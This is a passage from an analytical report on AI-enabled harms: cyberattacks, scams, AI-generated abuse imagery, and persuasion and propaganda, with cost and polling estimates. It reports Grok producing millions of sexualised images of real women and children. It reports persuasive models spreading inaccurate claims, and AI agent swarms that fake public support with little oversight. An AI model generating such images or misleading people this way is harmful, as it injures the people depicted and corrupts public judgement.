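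Governments have been among the victims. On 30 November 2026 Canada disclosed that attackers who apparently used AI had been active in its networks for weeks. The same day the British prime minister said AI had enabled an attack that forced some welfare and pensions services offline, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). The European Commission had detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October and was still restoring a few applications four weeks later. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) lists other recent attacks or warnings in Italy, Switzerland, Czechia and the United States, not all of which involved AI.

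Canadian officials said that many of the techniques and flaws were well known and that AI let attackers find and use them faster. That fits the third row of the table above. The evidence so far suggests that AI favours attackers against owners who are slow to fix flaws in their systems. Whether it also favours them against well-run networks is much less clear, because successful attacks make the news far more often than failed ones.

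### How to measure the balance

A fairer test would use AI for both attack and defence. AISI could run the same attack many times on one network, with a defending model in half the runs that has the same budget as the attacker. It could then compare how often the attacker succeeds with and without the defender. AISI has said it will add active defences to its simulations.

Outside the laboratory, regulators could record when attackers first used each serious software flaw and when half the affected owners had installed the patch. If patching increasingly reached that level before the first attack as models improved, AI would be favouring defence, but if even well-funded organisations fell further behind attackers, it would be favouring attack. The total number of break-ins is a poorer measure because it also rises when more people turn to crime.

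### What the most expensive failures have cost

Attackers could have the advantage and still might not be able to cause a catastrophe. NotPetya, probably the most expensive cyberattack so far, did about $10 billion of damage. It entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread around the world, stopping work at ports, factories and drug manufacturers.

The closest comparison since then was an accident in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at 5.4 billion dollars.

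John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI cites this record as a reason for calm. In Transformer's 2025 article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, he said that very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He also thought that attacking critical infrastructure would be very hard for AI, because it would have to act by itself in unfamiliar systems. Zero Energy has weakened the second point, since the Astra models did much of what he described. The cost figures still stand, but they come from a period when skilled people had to carry out every attack.

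The winter storm that hit Texas in February 2021 gives a better idea of what a long blackout would do. It cut power to more than 4.5 million homes, many of them for days. State officials counted 246 deaths. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic loss at 80 to 130 billion dollars, although the cold itself caused some of that. A blackout in one rich region can therefore cost about 100 billion dollars and kill far fewer than a million people.

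Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, has published estimates for imagined attacks. In a 2015 scenario written with the University of Cambridge, malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. In a 2023 scenario, attackers disrupt a major global payments system. The table compares all these events with NotPetya.

| Event | Cost | Multiple of NotPetya |
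|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 (accident) | $5.4 billion, largest American companies only | 0.5 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | 1 |
| Texas storm and blackout, 2021 (natural disaster) | $80–130 billion | 8–13 |
| Attack on American generators (imagined) | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | 24 to over 100 |
| Attack on a payments system (imagined) | $3.5 trillion over five years | 350 |

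The losses in the scenarios are far larger than real losses partly because the scenarios assume that the attack works. Lloyd's sells insurance against such losses, so it has a financial interest in the subject. The scenarios show how large the damage could be, but they are not forecasts.

The threshold of 100 billion dollars is also easier to reach than it sounds. The world economy produces about that much every eight hours, so an attack could pass the threshold and leave most of the economy intact.

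### What would make an attack much worse

One condition is software that many organisations share. CrowdStrike's update reached fewer than 1% of Windows computers, and the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. An attacker who controlled a similar update would not withdraw it and could destroy data as well as crash machines. But a single repair to shared software protects everyone who installs it.

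A cyberattack would do more damage if one failure led to others. Water companies need electricity for their pumps, shops need electricity and telephone networks to take card payments, and repair crews need to buy fuel. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes a large share of American medical claims, and many pharmacies and hospitals struggled to get paid for weeks.

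Differences in equipment have given power companies some protection, because attackers who learn how to disrupt one company often have to start again with the next. AI could weaken that protection by doing the separate work for dozens of companies at once, so the labour it saves may matter more here than the new flaws it finds. In AISI's industrial simulation, three of ten attempts on one undefended system succeeded. That gives this worry some support, but keeping a national grid offline would be much harder.

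The harm from a cyberattack probably depends most on recovery time. If a blackout costs a region five billion dollars of output a day, it would cost about one billion over six hours and 100 billion over 20 days. When hackers cut off about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored the power within hours, largely by operating switches by hand. The Texas grid came within five minutes of a total collapse in 2021, and its operators said a restart could have taken weeks or months. Large transformers are harder to replace than data because manufacturers often build them to order, which can take more than a year.

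Deaths would also rise faster as a blackout continued. Hospitals have generators for the first days and towns have some stored water, so most people can survive a short failure. To kill a million people, an attack would have to deprive a very large population of water, food and medical care for weeks, despite efforts to restore them.

Attackers must also want this result. Criminals need victims who can pay, and a government that attacks shared software may damage its own economy. NotPetya, for example, spread back to Russia and hit the oil company Rosneft. These restraints are weaker in a war, and some extremists do not have them. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's power grid could lead to military retaliation, which might kill far more people than the blackout.

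### Are the warnings of hundreds of billions credible?

Many people inside AI companies expect a large-scale attack within six to twelve months, most likely one that disrupts financial services, the internet, or even power and water, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Amodei has warned about a swarm of agents doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in an attack nobody ordered, but people could also try to cause the same damage on purpose. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched".

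AI executives know more about what the next models can do, and security specialists know more about how networks fail and recover, so neither group is an obvious authority on the whole question. A single attack causing $200 billion in damage, 20 times as much as NotPetya, looks possible but would need several of the conditions above together. The attacks of autumn 2026 lacked at least one of them, because the victims restored most services within days or weeks.

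Governments could learn a lot about the worst case by requiring power, water and payment companies to practise working without their normal networks for a week and to publish how long they took to restore service. They could also find out which suppliers these companies share and how many spare transformers exist. If most companies could restart by hand within two days, even a successful attack would probably cost closer to the 10 billion dollars that NotPetya cost than to the losses in the Lloyd's scenarios. If the water stopped on the third day of an exercise and nobody could restart the pumps without the grid, the higher estimates would be much more credible.

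## Can fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse add up to a catastrophe?

Fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse harm people one at a time, unlike a cyberattack that stops a region's water supply for weeks, and no single case comes near the usual thresholds for a catastrophe. But most people are more likely to encounter these crimes than any other misuse of AI, and millions of cases might together weaken a society until it collapses.

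### What AI adds to old crimes

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fakes who looked and sounded like senior colleagues. A familiar face and voice used to be good evidence of who was calling, but software can now copy both from recordings that many people have already put online.

AI can also automate scams that depend on long conversations. In a romance or investment scam, a criminal may spend weeks winning someone's trust, and gangs in South-East Asia have forced thousands of captives to do this work. A language model can hold thousands of such conversations at once and tailor each one to what the victim says.

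AI has changed sexual abuse mainly by letting offenders make fake intimate images from ordinary photographs. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, collects reports of online abuse. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases in which a child refused to send a nude image and the offender made a fake one to use as blackmail. Refusing to send pictures therefore no longer protects a child from this kind of blackmail.

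### Why a less convincing scam can make more money

A scam makes a profit if enough of its targets pay to cover the cost of talking to all of them:

break-even success rate = cost of one conversation ÷ amount taken from each person who pays

Suppose that a worker spends ten hours on each target at $5 an hour, and that each victim loses $2,000. To break even, the scam has to succeed with one target in 40. If an AI system can hold the same conversation for 50 cents, one in 4,000 is enough. The table applies these invented numbers to 10,000 targets.

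| Who holds the conversation | Success rate | Victims | Money taken | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 5% | 500 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Workers | 1% | 100 | $200,000 | $500,000 | –$300,000 |
| AI | 1% | 100 | $200,000 | $5,000 | $195,000 |
| AI | 0.1% | 10 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| AI | 0.02% | 2 | $4,000 | $5,000 | –$1,000 |

An AI scam can be much less persuasive than a human one and still make a profit. AI also weakens defences that used to be good enough. If banks blocked nine payments in ten, the workers' success rate would fall from 5 to 0.5 per cent and they would lose money, but the AI system's would fall from 1 to 0.1 per cent and it would still make a profit. People with small savings also become profitable to target. At a 1 per cent success rate, the workers must take $5,000 from each victim to break even, while the AI system needs only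 $50.

The calculation leaves out the cost of phone numbers, bank accounts to receive the money, and laundering. AI does less to reduce these costs. If they came to $5 per target, the automated scam would have to succeed with about one target in 360, eleven times as often as without them. Identity checks on new accounts and phone numbers can therefore make scams less profitable even if they never detect a fake voice.

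### What the fraud figures measure

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related losses separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to the trade site PPC Land, 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. Losses from all internet crime reported to the centre came to $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than the year before. The complaints that referred to AI made up about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of losses.

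The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which tend to be expensive with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't show that AI doubles what a criminal can take. AI scams also don't seem to fall unusually heavily on older people. AARP (2026), an American organisation for older people, puts their losses at $352 million, which is 39 per cent of AI-related losses, compared with 37 per cent of all losses.

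The count depends on what victims noticed. They may not realize that a voice was cloned, or they may blame AI for a good human mimic. The FBI says its figure may be too low. A rough upper limit is $15.4 billion, the combined losses from the frauds in IC3's list of the costliest crimes that rely most on winning trust or posing as someone else: investment scams, business email compromise (in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier), fake technical support, romance scams and government impersonation. AI surely did not play a part in all of them.

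Even where criminals used AI, the scam might have worked without it. Reported losses rose by about 57 per cent a year between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that period. Losses have since risen by about 27 per cent a year. AI did not start this growth, though it may have helped to sustain it.

### Counting abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Of the AI-generated videos, 65 per cent fell into the most extreme legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos.

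IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) states that the total rose by only 14 per cent, which implies that the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to a little over 4,500. That number has since risen again. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025.

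AI-generated material is still a small part of what the charity finds. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated material in 2025, up from 193. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds that year, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026), so about one in 635 contained such material.

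American figures show a far larger increase, but most of it comes from reports by Amazon, which said none of them concerned AI-generated material. Reports to NCMEC that mentioned generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI business filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and these contained nothing investigators could act on. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for different reasons. Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for known abuse images. For six months, news reports had presented 380,000 of these reports as evidence of a flood of AI-made images.

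Only about 7,000 of the 1.5 million reports clearly concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and a written request. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds that year. But companies fail to recognise some AI-made material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while companies had labelled just over 11,000.

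Counts of victims are smaller but easier to interpret. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-made material in 2024 and 2025. In many cases, the child knew the offender. In Britain, children made 420 reports of faked sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these fakes may come from ordinary editing software.

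### Grok in January 2026

On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs with Grok. Many users asked it to undress real women and children or put them in sexual poses. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimate that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women within nine days.

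The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the AI chatbot Grok generated 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that about 23,000 of them showed children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok had made and classed 65 per cent of the sample as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

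With a sample of that size, the chance error in the 3 million figure is only about 1 per cent. The estimate for children depends on about 100 images in the sample, so chance could have moved it by a fifth in either direction. How the group classified the images matters more than chance, because it used AI to help sort them and a finished picture does not show whether the person in it had consented. The two estimates do agree fairly well on women, since Newswav gives the group's figure as almost two million.

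X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added restrictions on undressing people in images on 14 January. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation "disgusting and shameful", and Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, welcomed the new limits but continued its investigation.

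AI's role is much clearer here than in the fraud figures, because Grok made every image and the feature launched on a known date. X could also restrict the feature for everyone at once, which no company can do with an open-weight model.

### Measured against 100 billion dollars

Reported losses from AI-related fraud in the United States in 2025 were less than 1 per cent of the $100 billion threshold, and reported losses from all internet crime were about a fifth of it. If reported internet crime losses kept growing by 26 per cent a year, they would pass the threshold in 2032.

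Worldwide losses from fraud may already have passed the threshold. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group, used surveys to estimate losses from scams of all kinds at $1.03 trillion in its 2024 report and $442 billion a year later. The gap shows how rough these estimates are, but even the lower one is over four times the threshold. These losses have not caused any civilisation to collapse. They are spread across millions of people, and most of the money passes to criminals, whereas a blackout stops goods and services from being produced at all.

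Thresholds in deaths and dollars are even less useful for sexual abuse, because they would measure little of the harm to the children in these images, however many children were harmed. A society can have a moral problem this grave without being close to collapse.

### How small harms could break a society

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that many smaller disruptions can weaken institutions over years, until a shock they would once have survived causes a collapse from which nobody can recover. She calls this an accumulative existential catastrophe, as opposed to a decisive one, which is caused by a sudden large event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. She therefore considers adding up losses the wrong test.

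A disturbance in one part of society can weaken the whole by spreading to other parts, and feedback can make it stronger. For example, governments might respond to disorder with more surveillance, citizens might resist, and governments might then increase surveillance again. Kasirzadeh imagines this happening by 2040, when fakes have made even private messages unreliable, thieves break in through household devices, and automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Her scenario also includes political manipulation, bioterrorism and attacks on power grids, so fraud and abuse need not bring down a society by themselves.

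Whether these crimes could add up to a catastrophe depends as much on how well societies recover as on how much crime they suffer. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose that new harms add five units of damage to institutions each year, and that institutions repair a tenth of the accumulated damage each year. The damage levels off at 50 units, where repair equals new harm. If a recession would cause a collapse only when damage exceeded 60 units, the society would survive. But if institutions repaired only a twentieth of the damage each year, it would pass 60 units after about 18 years, even with the same yearly harm.

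Fraud brought down Albania's government in 1997. By 1996 about two-thirds of Albanians had put money into pyramid schemes, whose debts came to almost half of the country's yearly output. When the schemes failed the next year, rioters looted army depots and some 2,000 people died. By comparison, reported internet crime in the United States costs about 0.07 per cent of yearly output. Albania held elections within months, and its economy was growing again the following year. The case supports Kasirzadeh's claim that financial harm can spread into politics and violence, but not the claim that the damage would be permanent. She does not say where the threshold for an irreversible collapse lies, so her hypothesis is hard to test.

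### How well societies adapt

Banks and shops have beaten particular kinds of fraud many times. Visa reported that counterfeit-card fraud fell by 87 per cent between 2015 and 2019 at American shops that had switched to chip cards. Many criminals moved to online purchases, where the chip gave no protection.

Britain has gone further against scams in which the victim makes the payment. Banks began to check the recipient's name in 2020, and since October 2024 they have had to refund most victims up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to stop a suspicious transfer. According to the trade body UK Finance, losses from such scams fell from £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024, while voice cloning and chatbots were spreading. Losses rose by 12 per cent in the first half of 2025.

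Some defences don't require anyone to recognise a fake. A company can require a second person to approve large payments, or require staff to call back on a number they already have. Either rule might have stopped the Arup theft. Warnings help too. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI alerted about 8,000 victims and estimated that it had saved them over $500 million, an average of more than $60,000 each.

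Adaptation also makes payments slower, people without the right documents may lose access to a bank, and honest callers get no answer. It works much less well against sexual abuse, because nobody can recall every copy of an image the way a bank can refund stolen money. Services run by NCMEC and the IWF do help children get images taken down or blocked.

Kasirzadeh expects temporary recoveries within a long decline, so one year of lower fraud losses would not refute her. The most useful trend to follow is fraud losses as a share of national income, especially the low points after each new set of defences. If losses repeatedly fell back to their old level or below it, societies would be adapting. They would be falling behind if each low point were higher than the last and proving one's identity also kept getting harder and more expensive. Reported American losses have risen every year since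 2020, while British losses fell for three years after 2021. The two series cover different crimes, but the contrast suggests that rules about who pays for fraud may matter as much as the technology criminals use.

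## Can AI persuasion and propaganda disable a society's judgement?

A propagandist may want millions of people to believe something false or to stop trusting what is true. AI could help in three ways. Chatbots can change people's minds in conversation. AI can also run thousands of fake accounts that join a public debate and appear to agree with one another. And once anyone can make a convincing fake recording, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine one as fake. Researchers have carefully measured the effect of conversation in experiments with paid participants. They know much less about the effects of fake crowds and of dismissing real evidence as fake, and nobody has shown that AI propaganda has disabled a country's judgement.

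### Changing minds in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. The researchers asked 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, they moved 8.3 points towards the model's position when it was told only to be persuasive, and 10.6 points when it was told to supply facts and evidence. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

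Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point on average. Training a model to persuade did more. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to predict which of several replies would change the listener's mind most. With its help, a small open-weight model went from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist doesn't need a frontier model.

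The most persuasive models also tended to be the least accurate. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making models persuasive, because telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A campaign that didn't intend to lie could therefore spread many falsehoods just by choosing the most persuasive chatbot, which would be an accident rather than misuse.

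### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether skilled people persuade better than AI models. The 6,923 participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI system. The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

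| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the models to human speed and shortened their replies, the average number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were very bad at noticing false claims, as their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

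In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can affect behaviour as well as stated opinions, but giving away part of an unexpected £1 is much easier than changing one's vote.

Most of the effect on opinion faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any remaining effect on donations.

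### From one conversation to a country

Multiplying the share of adults who have such a conversation by the average shift among them gives a rough estimate of the effect on a whole country. The table uses invented shares and the measured shifts.

| Share of adults who have the conversation | National shift straight afterwards | National shift months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 points | 0.02 points |
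| 10% | 1.3 points | 0.19 points |
| 50% | 6.5 points | 0.95 points |

Moving national opinion by one point for most of a year would take one conversation each with more than half of all adults. Even that estimate assumes everyone responds like a paid volunteer and no rival campaign argues the opposite. Repeated conversations might have a larger or more lasting effect, but these experiments did not test that.

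A campaign that reached people just before an election would lose less of its effect by the time they voted, and a tiny shift can decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But an unfairly won election is a much smaller failure than a society losing the ability to tell what is true.

Few people outside an experiment would spend fifteen minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot, but people do ask chatbots their own questions. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) cites a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already got election details from an AI search summary. A company that quietly biased a popular assistant would already have an audience. The changes to Grok's answers show that owners can attempt this, although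 an assistant that gives brief answers may persuade less than one instructed to win an argument.

### Fake people who seem to agree

People also judge an idea by how many others seem to hold it. An influence operation is a coordinated and concealed attempt to change what a population believes or does, and many use fake accounts to imitate popular support. Older networks of fake accounts were fairly easy to detect because the accounts posted the same text at the same time.

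*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a more capable successor, the malicious swarm. This is a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas, which could join a community, learn its slang, test which messages work and stay for years.

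Such a swarm might need few accounts to fake a majority, because most members of an online group never post. Suppose that only 50 of a group's 1,000 members discuss a proposed law, with 30 against it and 20 in favour. Eleven fake supporters would create an apparent majority in favour, 31 to 30.

Schroeder and colleagues also fear damage to the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of a group's average judgement to beat an expert's. This depends on people making different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people estimate the cost of a policy and each is typically wrong by 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by about 0.6 per cent. If a shared influence gives any two people's errors a correlation of only 0.1, the typical error of the average rises to about 6 per cent, and adding more people hardly helps. A swarm could therefore make a society's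 collective judgement worse without persuading anyone very much.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and evidence from real communities is scarce. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments under invented identities on a Reddit debating forum, without telling members until afterwards. The researchers dropped plans to publish after an outcry, so their claims about the comments' persuasiveness were never peer reviewed. The episode is still good evidence that fake participants can take part in a debate for months, at least among strangers.

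Researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, the best-studied large influence operation. Just 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to its posts. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people had to run that campaign by hand and that it also aimed to spread distrust. AI would remove much of the labour, but it would not by itself bring the posts to people who were not already inclined to read them.

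### Making genuine evidence deniable

Fakes can do damage even if nobody believes them, because they weaken real evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a minister takes bribes, and then you see a video of him taking one. Assume such a video appears for half of all guilty ministers. The table shows how much the video should convince you, depending on how often someone fakes one of an innocent minister.

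| Chance of a fake video if the minister is innocent | Chance that he is guilty, given the video |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 50% | 10% |

In the last row, viewers learn nothing from the video, even if it is genuine. This affects careful people as much as gullible ones, because lower confidence is the correct response when fakes are so common. A second, independent recording would raise the 53 per cent to about 92 per cent. But a swarm could supply fake witnesses too, so viewers would also have to find out whether the two sources were independent.

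Politicians have already dismissed real evidence as AI-generated. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at a Detroit airport rally, although thousands of people had attended and many had filmed it. Researchers call the benefit that liars gain from doubt about what is real the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support when voters had read about the scandal, but mostly failed to when voters had seen a video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was common, so false denials of video may work better today.

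Fakes can also distort the record of a real event. After a Border Patrol agent shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in 2026, an AI-made picture falsely showed him on his knees with a pistol at his head. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* reports that mainstream news media and at least one American lawmaker circulated it. People who learn that a news outlet ran a fake picture of a killing have a reason to doubt its genuine pictures too.

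### What the sceptics got right

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were exaggerated. Most people get their news from mainstream sources and see little false content, while those who see a lot of it usually go looking for it. Producing more would therefore change little, because people's attention limits how much of it they see. Better fakes would also add little, since crude ones already satisfied people who wanted to believe them. They also doubted the effect of personalisation, and the later finding that tailored arguments add less than half a point supports them.

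The 2024 elections mostly went as the sceptics expected. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 examples of AI use in elections, found no deceptive intent in half of them, and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the influence operations OpenAI found that spring got little attention from real people, some of whom replied only to call the posts fake.

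Romania is an important exception. In December 2024 its constitutional court cancelled a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner of the first round. How many votes the campaign changed, and how much AI contributed, is unclear. Yet suspicion of manipulation was enough for the court to void millions of genuine votes. Schroeder and colleagues warn that doubts about institutions could similarly make it acceptable to postpone an election or reject its result.

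The evidence from 2024 is reassuring about fake pictures and articles, but much less so about long conversations with AI or swarms of AI agents, because hardly anyone had used these on a large scale by then.

### What operations have achieved since 2025

Investigators often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content that stays in a single community on one platform) to six. The table gives ratings that AI companies have published for operations that used their models. OpenAI rated the Argentine operation and the one with an invented scholar, and Anthropic rated the others.

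| Operation | Output | Category |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts on X | 2 |
| One man in Bangladesh | About 300 invented stories, for livestreams | 3 |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Articles and comments, some in regional news outlets | 4 (low end) |
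| Russian-origin articles under the name of an invented scholar | Commentary on African news websites | 4 (low end) |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts on an FM station | 4 |

The amount of text an operation produced had little effect on how far it spread. The French network published in about 20 languages and drew hardly any readers, while the operations in category four placed their material with outlets that already had an audience. Anthropic says most of the content it found attracted little or no genuine engagement, and that state broadcasters reached the largest number of real people.

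OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to a Russian network who generated seven tweets from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers, so the audience probably mattered far more than the writing.

Operators can also pay for an audience. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes two fake videos about an American Senate candidate, which researchers attributed to a Russian group called Storm-1516. A new account posted the videos, 15 suspected bots shared them at once, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings shared one of them. That video reached roughly 857,000 views within a day. The view count does not measure how many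 people watched to the end, believed the claim or changed their vote.

Independent research suggests that AI mainly makes propaganda cheaper to produce. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russian-linked website that began using AI in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and American readers found them about as persuasive as its earlier articles.

As in the surveillance cases, the companies can see only their own customers' activity, and they often stop an operation before it can build an audience. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. According to OpenAI, the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI also reported that the effort ran AI models on its own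 computers, and the companies may be unable to see its most successful work.

Political parties now use the technology openly. The Standard reports that by October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 AI-generated political advertisements, worth over $137 million, in the American midterm campaign, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 cycle. One of them, described in The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), shows a fake James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate, reciting posts that the real Talarico wrote years earlier. A ban on foreign operations would not cover advertisements like this.

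### How bad judgement could feed a larger disaster

Propaganda kills few people directly, so it would probably have to worsen another danger, such as an epidemic, to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine prevents 90 per cent of infections. The epidemic shrinks if more than 74 per cent of people are vaccinated. If a propaganda campaign reduced uptake from 76 to 72 per cent, each case would lead to 1.06 new ones instead of 0.95, and the epidemic would grow.

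The fact that AI's effect on people fades offers less protection here, because they may have to decide about a vaccine within days. But the danger depends on the country being close to the threshold, and such slow growth would leave time for other measures. Lies have lowered vaccination rates without AI. After a fraudulent 1998 paper linked the MMR vaccine to autism, uptake in England fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to 80 per cent in 2003–04. The fall took several years and depended heavily on newspaper coverage.

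Starting a war takes even less persuasion, because only a few officials need to believe something false. In August 1964 the American government reported a second North Vietnamese attack on its ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. The attack almost certainly never happened, but Congress authorised the use of force within days. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read an invented story about an Israeli nuclear threat and publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel replied that the story was false, and nothing further happened.

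AI played no part in either case, but it can now imitate people whom officials trust. In 2024 someone used a deepfake of Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister, to hold a video call with the American senator Ben Cardin. The Cipher Brief's *Lawmakers ‘Bullseye and Bait’ in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns* says the aim was to obtain sensitive information about Ukrainian weapons. Cardin grew suspicious of the questions and ended the call. A leader with ten minutes to respond to a reported missile launch would have less time to check, although armed forces also rely on radar and satellites, whose data is much harder to fake than a video call. Deniability creates the opposite danger: a government may ignore a true warning because it resembles a fake.

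### The measurement that is missing

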